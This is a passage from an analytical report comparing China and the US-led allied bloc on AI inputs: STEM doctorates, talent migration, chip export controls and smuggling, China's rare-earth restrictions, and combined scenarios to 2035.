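| United States | 44,700 |
| United Kingdom | 16,000 |
| Germany | 14,000 |
| France | 10,400 |
| South Korea | 8,600 |
| Japan | 6,500 |
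| **Six allied countries** | **100,200** |

China overtook the United States in 2019, but these six allies together awarded almost twice as many doctorates as China in 2022. The full bloc's lead was larger, because the table omits Canada, Australia, Taiwan, Italy, Spain and many smaller members. If the omitted members awarded 40,000 doctorates, which is a rough guess, the bloc's total was 2.6 times China's.

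### What happened to the 2021 forecast

The best-known forecast in this field is *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It predicted that in 2025 China would award about 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the United States about 40,000.

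The forecast for China is based on the number of students who enter doctoral programmes. In the past, about 93 students graduated for every 100 who had entered six years earlier. In 2019, 83,134 students began STEM doctorates, which gave a forecast of 77,179 graduates in 2025. The United States publishes no equivalent count of entrants, so the US forecast uses the recent rate of enrolment growth, 2.85% a year, as the assumed growth rate for graduates.

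The forecast for China was too low. China awarded 97,200 doctorates in all subjects in 2024 and 112,900 in 2025. In 2019, about 79% of Chinese doctorates were in the fields that CSET counts, and applying that share to the later totals gives the Chinese estimates below. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reimagining STEM Doctoral Training* (2026) gives a total of just under 46,000 American science and engineering doctorates in 2024. The American estimate adjusts that total to CSET's fields using the 2019 ratio.

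| STEM doctorates | Forecast | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | 69,500 | 77,000 |
| China, 2025 | 77,200 | 89,000 |
| United States, 2024 | 38,900 | 36,000 |

China reached the level forecast for 2025 about a year early, while the United States fell a little short. In 2024 China awarded just over twice as many STEM doctorates as the United States, rather than the forecast 1.8 times as many.

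One reason is that Chinese students finish sooner than the method assumes. Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that their estimates might be conservative because most students take only three to five years. When each year's intake is larger than the last, a shorter course means more graduates in any given year.

Part of the excess may also come from professional doctorates, which prepare people for jobs such as senior engineering or clinical medicine. China has been expanding these degrees, but CSET meant to count only research degrees. The number of new researchers may therefore have grown more slowly than the number of doctorates.

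### Doctorates in the 2030s

The same method can extend the forecast to 2031, because most of the students who will graduate by then have already enrolled. China admitted 171,100 doctoral students in 2024 and 201,600 in 2025. If 93 graduate for every 100 who entered, China will award about 159,000 doctorates in 2030 and 187,000 in 2031. The 2031 figure would be two thirds higher than the 2025 figure. The 2021 forecast was too low, so these figures may be too low as well.

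About 65% of China's doctorates in 2022 were in science and engineering, as the National Science Board defines those fields. At that share, China would award 122,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2031. If the number awarded in each of the six allied countries in the earlier table grows at the American rate of the past decade, those countries will award about 112,000, and the whole allied bloc about 156,000.

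| Science and engineering doctorates | 2022 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 53,000 | 122,000 |
| Allied bloc, rough estimate | 140,000 | 156,000 |
| Ratio gap | 2.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Absolute gap | 87,000 | 34,000 |

Unlike the lead in compute, this one shrinks by both measures, because China's yearly increase in doctorates is already several times the bloc's.

After 2031 the result depends on how many students China admits from 2026 on. If the intake grows by 10% a year, China will pass the bloc around 2034; if it grows by 5%, around 2038. If the intake stays at its 2025 level, China will remain behind. The intake grew by 18% in 2025, but that rate is unlikely to last because universities need supervisors and laboratories for each new student. The late 2030s are therefore a reasonable central guess for when China will pass the bloc.

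The number of allied graduates could also fall short. American 13- and 14-year-olds scored 27 points lower on an international mathematics test in 2023 than the same age group did in 2019. The 2023 group will reach 18 around 2027 and the usual age for a doctorate around 2037. The National Science Board finds that, among students who began a STEM degree, 71% of those in the top fifth for high-school mathematics completed one, compared with 34% of those in the bottom fifth.

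Some allies have demographic problems like China's. South Korea's births fell by almost half between 2015 and 2023. France shows little sign of rapid growth in doctorates. The number awarded fell by 3% in 2024 after a post-pandemic catch-up, although the number of new doctoral students rose by 3.2%, according to Université Paris Cité.

### What the totals include

The definition of STEM can decide which country is ahead. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted the doctorates of 2019 in three ways:

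| Fields counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 49,498 | 33,759 |
| STEM without health sciences | 39,830 | 30,609 |
| Science and engineering with social sciences | 41,890 | 43,398 |

China was well ahead under the first two definitions. The United States was still slightly ahead under the third, which the National Science Board uses, because social sciences are much more popular there. CSET's projections put China ahead under all three by 2025, so the choice of definition now affects only the size of China's lead over the United States.

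Chinese officials use a much broader definition. China produces more than 5 million STEM graduates a year, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. That is almost as many as the bachelor's degrees China awards in all subjects. The figure almost certainly includes graduates of three-year vocational colleges, who numbered 5.7 million in 2025. Many of them may become useful technicians, but comparing the 5 million figure with American bachelor's degrees would be misleading.

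For AI, the subjects graduates study matter more than the total number of graduates. China awarded about 30,000 doctorates in engineering and computer science in 2022, twice as many as the United States did in 2023. Only a small share of these graduates work on AI or chips. The National Science Board counts about 1,500 computing doctorates a year among foreign students in the United States, roughly three fifths of all US computing doctorates. The US total is therefore about 2,500 a year, or 6% of the country's science and engineering doctorates. A few thousand people choosing a different field or employer could change the supply of AI researchers more than tens of thousands of extra doctorates in other sciences would.

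### Quality and jobs

Evidence up to 2019 suggests that China had not lowered its standards during this rapid growth. About 43% of Chinese doctorates in 2019 came from a group of 42 elite universities, 36 of which ranked among the world's top 500. Universities run by the central government, which are generally better than local ones, accounted for about 65% of the growth in new doctoral students between 2015 and 2019.

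More recent evidence supports this but comes from the government. The education minister said in 2025 that universities in the "Double First-Class" programme, a longer list of favoured institutions, train 80% of the country's doctoral graduates (GMT8 Press' *"Double first-class" construction of universities significantly serving national major strategies* (2025)). Neither figure measures how well students are taught. Since the intake in 2025 was roughly double that of 2019, a decline in supervision might not show until the late 2020s.

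China produced 31% of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024 and the United States 12%. But in several fields, including computer science and materials science, American authors had a higher share of highly cited articles in 2022, according to the National Science Board.

China also has trouble finding suitable work for its graduates. The official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who are not students reached nearly 19% in August 2025. Yet manufacturers lack skilled workers. They were short of 20 million technical workers in 2020, and by 2022 about 44% of companies reported that hiring was a major challenge, according to Times Higher Education. More degrees add little to AI development if the graduates lack the skills employers want.

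Doctoral graduates do better than most, though some studies find that a majority do little or no research in their jobs. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that in the United States, too, fewer than half of people with doctorates work in research and development. Both countries could therefore expand their research workforce by recruiting people who already have the training, provided their skills are up to date.

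### Where graduates end up working

A degree count assigns people to the country where they studied. This somewhat overstates American supply, because some foreign students leave after graduating. Students on temporary visas earned 38% of US science and engineering doctorates in 2024, and 61% of those in computer and information sciences.

Most foreign students stay after earning their doctorates, however. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 73% lived in the United States in 2023. For Chinese citizens, the largest group, the share was 83%. Of the Chinese citizens who graduated between 2012 and 2014, 85% still lived there about ten years later.

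About 16,300 foreign students a year earned US science and engineering doctorates from 2020 to 2023, including 5,800 from China. The table combines those averages with the degree counts for 2022 to show how much migration could matter. It assumes that every Chinese graduate who leaves the United States returns to China.

| Assumption | New doctorates in the United States | New doctorates in China |
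|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays where they studied | 44,700 | 53,400 |
| People stay at recent rates | 40,300 | 54,400 |
| All Chinese graduates return home | 35,500 | 59,200 |
| All foreign graduates leave | 28,400 | 59,200 |

If every Chinese graduate returned to China, its lead over the United States would grow from about 35% to 67%. But China would gain only 4,800 people this way, fewer than its own universities added in 2025 alone, so a break in migration would hurt the United States more than it would help China. The U.S. losses would fall heavily on computing and engineering, where foreign students are most common.

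About 79% of Chinese students who graduated between 2020 and 2023 planned to stay in the United States, down from 83% in 2012 to 2015. But the share with a definite job or research post there rose from 49% to 60%, so there was no sign of a large return to China by 2023.

These figures mostly predate recent changes in American policy. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Federal agencies have also slowed research proposals and tightened access for foreign-born researchers, according to Ground News' *China surpasses US in research spending*. But Donald Trump has also announced that he will allow up to 600,000 Chinese students into American universities, according to Asia Times.

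The first effects appeared among master's students. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, the number of foreign students taking science and engineering master's degrees in the United States fell by 24%, to about 160,000. The number of Indian students fell by 39%, and the number of Chinese students by only 8%. Doctoral enrolment changed little, so any effect on the number of doctorates is unlikely to show before the early 2030s.

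Cuts to research funding could reduce doctoral places more directly. Federal agencies supported 14% of the nearly 600,000 full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024, or about 84,000. If a 20% cut in federal research funding reduced this support proportionally, about 17,000 students would lose it. Universities and companies might pay for some of them instead.

The bloc as a whole is less exposed than the United States to a loss of foreign students, because many students who avoid American universities go to other members. From 2017 to 2023, the number of foreign students fell by 3% in the United States but rose by 85% in Canada, 72% in the United Kingdom and 63% in Germany. These four countries, with Australia, France and Japan, had 3.4 million foreign students in 2023, about 17 times as many as China, whose total has fallen since 2020. Unless the other allies also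 restrict foreign students, the bloc will keep attracting talent that degree forecasts based on births leave out.

### Shortages in chip factories

Both sides report a shortage of chip engineers despite their many graduates. In 2023 the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that American chip companies would create about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them could go unfilled. About two fifths of the unfilled jobs would be for technicians, most of whom need a certificate or a two-year degree. South Korea's industry association forecast a shortage of 54,000 workers by 2031. Chinese industry reports from the early 2020s put China's shortage at 200,000 or more, out of a needed workforce of nearly 800,000.

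Industry associations have a reason to predict large worker shortages, because they want governments to pay for training and admit more foreign workers. Their forecasts also assume that factories open on schedule. Delayed plants need fewer people, so the predicted shortage may never occur.

The Chinese gap equals only about 4% of the bachelor's degrees that China awards in a year, but experience is scarce. Engineers learn to raise a factory's yield largely by working in one, and SMIC can offer practice with DUV machines but not with EUV. Higher pay elsewhere also draws people away, since graduates with the right mathematics can often work for software companies instead of chip factories.

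The allies have experienced engineers, but many live far from where new factories are being built. When TSMC postponed its first Arizona plant in 2023, it blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. New factories in the United States, Japan and Germany will compete for the same specialists during the late 2020s. A new plant can therefore stay below its planned output for years, even in a country with plenty of engineering graduates.

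China's larger graduating classes will help it most in the 2030s, once the engineers it is hiring today have ten years of experience. Before then, China and the allied democracies can add experienced people mainly by hiring them from each other or by keeping older workers longer, unless AI systems take over part of the work.

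## Export controls, chip sales and mineral restrictions

Most forecasts of AI inputs assume that trade rules stay roughly as they are. The United States and its allies decide which chips, memory and machines companies may sell to China, while China decides which minerals may leave the country and which foreign chips its companies may buy. Each rule affects a different input, and some take years to have their full effect.

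### What each control does

| Control | What it reduces | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI chip sales | China's imports of compute | Within months |
| Ban on renting chips abroad | Compute that Chinese developers use outside China | Within months |
| Ban on HBM sales | The number of chips China can finish | When stockpiles run out |
| Ban on chipmaking tools | Growth of Chinese factories | Over several years |
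| Ban on servicing tools | Output of factories that already exist | Gradually, as machines wear out |

The memory ban shows how long an export ban can take to have an effect, since Huawei is only now using up the HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024. Chipmaking tools last much longer than that stockpile. A lithography machine can work for decades if maintained, so a ban on new machines leaves existing factories running.

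The effect of a control also depends on which input is scarcest. As long as memory limits Huawei's output, a new restriction on logic tools would hardly change it. Controls on lithography would matter more if Chinese memory production grew fast enough for logic chips to become the limit.

### The rules up to December 2026

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and restricts advanced tools |
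| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict some advanced tools, and the US extends its ban to chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20, an even weaker Nvidia chip, and starts granting them in the summer |
| Autumn 2025 | Chinese regulators ban purchases of the H20 |
| 8 December 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales of the H200 |
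| November 2026 | The US proposes to stop Chinese cloud companies renting advanced chips abroad |
| December 2026 | Congress considers adding three export-control bills to the yearly defence bill |

The H200 decision was a large change in the formal rules. McGuire calculates that the chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the threshold for American export controls.

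Few H200s have reached China legally. Nvidia said H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was about $96 billion, so these sales came to less than $1 billion, or just over 30,000 chips at most, at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Nvidia had licences to sell more, but Chinese restrictions prevented it.

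Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. The H200 shipments put it slightly above zero in mid-2026, but the company's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 again assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### If China bought three million H200s

When the administration announced the H200 decision, much larger sales seemed possible. McGuire described a scenario in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027, and calculated that 3 million would exceed Chinese production in any year before 2028 or 2029.

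This estimate is generous to Chinese factories because it uses McGuire's high case for Huawei. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 3 million H200s equal 3 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e with Chinese-made memory in 2028. On that forecast, China's annual production would not reach 3 million H100e until 2029 or 2030.

The effect on China's stock would be just as large. Adding 7.5 million H200s to the 2.2 million H100e that China reported in June 2026 would bring the total to 9.7 million, almost the official target for 2030, even if Chinese factories made no more chips.

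McGuire estimates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each received a quarter of the 2026 shipment and put it in one data centre, each company's data centre would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest one running in December 2025.

Such sales could also reduce the supply for everyone else, because HBM is scarce worldwide. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of it, so 3 million would need 423 million gigabytes, about a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 supply in Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's newer chips do far more arithmetic per gigabyte, so the company could use the same memory to make about 6 million H100e for other customers.

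| New compute in 2026 | Huawei's output plus H200 imports | Nvidia's other customers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No H200 sales to China | 0.9 million H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 to 1 |
| 3 million sold, with extra memory available | 3.9 million | 23 million | 6 to 1 |
| 3 million sold, with memory fixed | 3.9 million | 17 million | 4.4 to 1 |

The last row is a worst case, since Nvidia could fill some orders with H200s it had already made. But the main effect comes from China's gain rather than the allies' loss, because Huawei's output is so small that any large shipment from Nvidia would far exceed it.

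### The B30A scenarios

The other much-discussed chip is the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell for the Chinese market. It would have one logic die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as the B300, and offer half the performance at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally capable cluster of B300s. Weakening each chip therefore does little to limit a buyer who can order twice as many.

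The think tank modelled how chip sales to China in 2026 would change the American lead. It assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s that year and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. Three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China would stay in the United States, and the rest would go to its partners. The scenarios differ in how many chips reach China and in whether manufacturers can make more to fill Chinese orders.

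| Scenario for 2026 | Share of American chips reaching China | US compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 0% | 31 times |
| 4% smuggled, extra supply | 3.8% | 11.7 times |
| 4% smuggled, fixed supply | 4% | 11.2 times |
| Nvidia sells B30As, extra supply | 14% | 4.0 times |
| Nvidia sells B30As, fixed supply | 16% | 3.4 times |
| All American chip companies sell freely | about 44% | 0.9 times |

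IFP bases its figure for B30A sales on the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 3.4 in the fifth row and the 44% in the last row follow from IFP's assumptions.

In the last scenario, China ends up with 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States. This is very unlikely, because China would have to obtain nearly half of all American AI chips, including those of Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them. Before the controls, China accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

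The 31-fold lead is also uncertain because it depends on a very small estimate of Chinese production. Epoch AI's later forecast of 1.5 million Huawei chips would match about 245,000 B300s in peak speed. Using that figure lowers the lead without sales or smuggling from 31-fold to 21-fold. The lead with B30A sales and extra supply falls only from 4.0-fold to 3.8-fold, because China's own production has little effect on the result once it can import in volume.

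These ratios leave out the allies' share of the chips. If all the chips sold to partners went to members of the allied bloc, the bloc would get 41 times as much new compute as China with no chip sales or smuggling to China, and about five times as much with B30A sales and extra supply.

### How much compute gets through anyway

Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, who sell the servers to data-centre operators and cloud companies. Any later owner can resell a server or move it to another country. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some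 boxes.

The number of chips that took this route remains unclear. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Blackwell chips turned up in November at a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says that, to his knowledge, it did not divert chips. *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed and other companies and has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

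IFP assumes that smugglers obtain 4% of American output. Applied to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2026, that would be about 920,000 H100e, slightly more than everything Huawei will make that year. Smuggling on this scale could double China's supply of new compute.

China's official statistics suggest a lower figure. In the first half of 2026, the country's reported AI compute grew by only about 160,000 H100e more than Huawei probably produced. That difference includes chips from other Chinese designers, legal imports and smuggled chips, but smuggling at 4% would have added 460,000 by itself. Either smugglers obtain much less than 4%, or the official count misses most of their chips. The count could easily miss them, because Beijing discourages purchases from Nvidia and the owners have little reason to report their chips.

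Enforcement has been weak so far. Insiders allege that leaders of the US Commerce Department impeded smuggling cases, and investigators there turned to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. Its expanded programme would cover more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number it will make in 2026.

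Huawei has also had chips made abroad through intermediaries. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for the company in 2023 and 2024. That is enough for about 1.5 million of Huawei's two-die 910C chips, or 1.2 million H100e, which is more than half of the compute China reported in June 2026. IFP adds that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip by October 2025 had found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of the apparent growth in SMIC's production may therefore have come from Huawei using stockpiled TSMC dies. Once those run out, SMIC will have to replace them before Huawei's total chip production can grow.

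Chinese companies can rent compute without importing chips. American rules have let them use advanced chips through foreign cloud services, but not own them. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

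At 2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100e per chip, one gigawatt of rented data centres would give Chinese developers 1.25 million H100e. About 0.7 gigawatts would equal Huawei's output for 2026. Rented chips don't appear in China's installed total, so a comparison of national stocks understates what Chinese developers can use and overstates what is left for allied developers. But the United States can end a rental much faster than it can recover a smuggled chip, and if the rules it proposed in November take effect, most of this supply could disappear within months.

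| Route | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Up to 0.9 million H100e in 2026 | IFP's assumption of 4% |
| Dies from TSMC | Up to 1.2 million H100e in total | McGuire's count of dies |
| Rented chips abroad | 1.25 million H100e per gigawatt | Assumed power and speed per chip |

### Three bills in Congress

In July 2026, American lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

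Tim Scott endorsed the three chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The best known of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would rule out the B30A scenarios for that period, but the government could still license H200s case by case.

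The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their tools. The act would also stop companies from repairing restricted machines in China, updating their software or training the people who run them (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). Washington has some leverage over the Dutch toolmaker ASML because the company makes its light sources in San Diego.

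The MATCH Act is the least certain of the bills. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and might not be included in this year's defence bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). He still expects enough support in Congress for further limits on exports to China.

The allies disagree about the bill. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, thinks it goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The European Commission wants allies to settle such restrictions by consultation. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+ notes that the Japanese toolmakers Canon,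 Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

The Netherlands and Japan already have their own restrictions on exporting advanced chipmaking tools, so their dispute with Washington is mainly about how far the restrictions should go and who decides. This makes a compromise more likely than a complete break. A compromise might ban servicing only at named factories, or exempt older machines.

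### What a servicing ban could do to Chinese factories

A servicing ban could have a larger long-term effect than a ban on new machines alone, because it would apply to every restricted foreign tool that China already has. The table shows what would happen to SMIC's advanced capacity under different invented loss rates, with losses beginning in 2027. It starts from the SemiAnalysis figure of 45,000 wafers a month in 2025 and adds the midpoint of Goldman's yearly forecasts.

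| Capacity lost each year | New capacity | Wafers a month in 2030 | Wafers a month in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As Goldman expects | 245,000 | 365,000 |
| 10% | As Goldman expects | 193,000 | 209,000 |
| 20% | As Goldman expects | 153,000 | 125,000 |
| 10% | Half as much from 2027 | 125,000 | 121,000 |

Losing even 10% of capacity each year would cut SMIC's 2035 capacity by more than two fifths. As its factories grow, SMIC has to replace more lost capacity each year, until its new machines only offset the losses and total capacity stops growing.

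The real losses might be smaller. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the memory maker YMTC in October 2022, and YMTC kept producing, though it could still get help from suppliers elsewhere. Chinese factories can stockpile spare parts, take parts from idle machines and hire engineers who used to work for the foreign suppliers. These methods work best for simple tools. ASML's immersion lithography machines are harder to maintain because they are so precise, so a ban would probably do the most damage in lithography.

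The ban would also need broad allied support. If Tokyo Electron left China but ASML stayed, or the reverse, the remaining company could keep its own machines running while Chinese firms concentrated on replacing the rest. Delaying the ban until 2027 would also give Chinese factories more time to buy parts.

### China's restrictions on minerals

China can put pressure on the allied side too, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chip factories and data centres need. The most important are the rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The IEA estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined about 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. China also produces almost all of the world's gallium and more than half of the germanium.

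AI chips contain very little of these materials, but the equipment used to make, power and connect the chips depends on them. Lithography machines use powerful rare-earth magnets to position wafers. Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the blades of gas turbines and the inside of etching tools. Gallium is used in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers, and germanium is used in optical fibre. A shortage could therefore delay the power supply for allied data centres and slow the production of their chips.

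China has tightened its export controls in stages. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the controls to seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The resulting magnet shortage led Ford to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

In October 2025 China went much further, adding five more rare earths to its controls and claiming authority over foreign products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would review licence applications case by case if the materials were for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for advanced memory, or for the tools that make them. A European toolmaker could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a machine to TSMC.

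Those rules did not take full effect. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. It also suspended the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until 27 November 2026. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. China's licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force. Because China suspended the other rules instead of abolishing them, it can reinstate them quickly.

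The allies can't replace Chinese supply quickly. A new rare-earth mine takes roughly eight years to develop, considerably longer than a chip factory, so one started after the April 2025 controls would open around 2033. China can also increase output and push prices below what a new mine needs to stay in business. The US government tried to remove that risk in July 2025 by guaranteeing the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years.

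Other remedies are faster than opening new mines. Companies can build refineries and magnet factories for ore from existing mines in California and Australia. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium is a by-product of refining zinc, so increasing their supply doesn't require new mines. The quantities needed are also small. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so a stockpile of several years' supply would be cheap.

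Japan's experience suggests that diversification works but takes time. After China cut off rare-earth shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and found ways to use less. Its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over more than a decade.

Mineral controls are evaded in the same way as chip controls. After the December 2024 ban, which also covered antimony, Chinese antimony continued to reach American buyers through Thailand and Mexico. The October 2025 rules were partly an attempt to close such routes by covering finished products abroad that contain the materials.

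If a severe shortage delayed Nvidia's growth by six months, its output in 2028 would be about 70 million H100e instead of nearly 100 million. That would still be about 70 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory. To close the gap, China would have to stop allied production for years. The allies could respond by withholding the tools and spare parts that Chinese factories need, so both sides have a reason to use these restrictions as threats and as leverage in negotiations.

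China's leverage from minerals may weaken several years before the allies' leverage from lithography does. If the allies pay for new mines and refineries now, they could meet most of their essential mineral needs by the early to mid-2030s, while China is unlikely to have commercial EUV production before the late 2030s.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Huang argues that banning American chips leaves Huawei with a protected market, where it can gain scale, improve its technology and set standards. According to EconoTimes, he told House investigators in December 2026 that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a world leader. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia also have to write software for Huawei's chips, which makes those chips more useful to other customers.

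Nvidia has a large financial interest in chip sales to China. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. McGuire puts China's share of the company's revenue before the controls at 20% to 25%, and a fifth of the latest figure would be more than $21 billion a quarter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking tools. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

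IFP disputes Huang's argument. It says Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's sales. It also argues that Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic suppliers whatever the United States did.

The United States lifted its ban on selling the H200 to China, but Chinese restrictions kept most of the chips out. Huawei therefore has a protected market even when Washington allows exports. This is strong evidence that selling more chips in 2026 would not have restored Nvidia's position.

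Beijing's turn against American chips is weaker evidence about the past, because it may have been a response to the bans of 2022 and 2023, which showed that Washington could cut off supply at any time. But China's drive for self-reliance is older than those bans. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015.

The same test counts against some predictions by supporters of the controls. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived or limited in scope. A year later, Beijing was still restricting chip imports, even of the much better H200. Sales of 3 million H200s a year therefore look unlikely even if Washington permits them, unless Huawei runs so short of memory that Beijing changes its mind.

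Chinese companies have been free to buy most older chips from abroad, but China's share of world production of these chips more than doubled between 2015 and 2025. Subsidies and a large home market were enough to build that industry without a foreign ban. This suggests that China would have tried to make its own AI chips even without export controls, but not that it would have tried as hard or moved as fast.

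Huang's argument is better supported for chipmaking tools. YMTC moved towards using mostly Chinese machines after the American restrictions of 2022, and Chinese toolmakers have since grown quickly and taken sales from foreign rivals. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but factories that can't buy a foreign tool have to test and improve a Chinese one.

However, a factory that becomes more self-reliant by using inferior Chinese tools may make fewer working chips than it would with the best foreign ones. The controls have probably helped Chinese toolmakers but hurt Chinese chip production, since SMIC still has to work without EUV.

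It is unclear how much of the recent rise in Chinese investment is due to export controls, because the AI boom has also increased demand for chips and raised memory prices, which would have drawn money into Chinese factories with or without controls. Alibaba's shift of money into domestic chip supply is more clearly linked to American policy, because it came in the same month as the proposal on renting chips abroad. But Alibaba also found that domestic computing power was developing faster than expected, so the two causes are hard to separate.

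The disagreement is partly about timing. In McGuire's scenario, American sales would give China 7.5 million H100e in two years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 and at least doubles its output each year. If American sales delayed that growth by one year, Huawei would make at least 6 to 9 million fewer H100e in 2030, enough to offset most or all of the imports. If the sales caused no delay, or if Chinese production grows more slowly than in the optimistic scenario, China would have a net gain of several million H100e when it needs them most.

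## Putting the inputs together: scenarios to 2035

By 2030 China should have far more spare electricity than the United States, and it already awards about twice as many STEM doctorates. But Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. An overall comparison depends on how far China's extra power and graduates can make up for its shortage of chips.

### An average or a bottleneck

One way to combine inputs is to average them, as Goujon and colleagues do in an index that runs from 0 to 4. They first score each side on its share of the world supply of each product. The allied bloc, for example, makes 86% of the tools for chemical vapour deposition, so it scores 3.4. They then average the product scores into categories, and the categories into eight "layers" that run from raw materials to apps. The semiconductor layer covers tools, materials, older chips, leading-edge chips and memory.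 The allies average 3.2 in that layer and China 0.6.

The alternative is a bottleneck rule, in which the scarcest input sets the limit and any surplus of the others goes to waste. The table applies both methods to three inputs.

| | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres, 2030 | 280 GW | about 110 GW | 72% |
| STEM doctorates, 2024 | 77,000 | 36,000 | 68% |
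| New compute, 2026 (Huawei and Nvidia) | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e | 4% |
| **Average** | | | **48%** |
| **Chips as the bottleneck** | | | **4%** |

The two countries are almost level when their inputs are averaged. Under the bottleneck rule, which counts only the scarcest input, China trails by a factor of 26, and building more power stations or universities would not narrow the gap.

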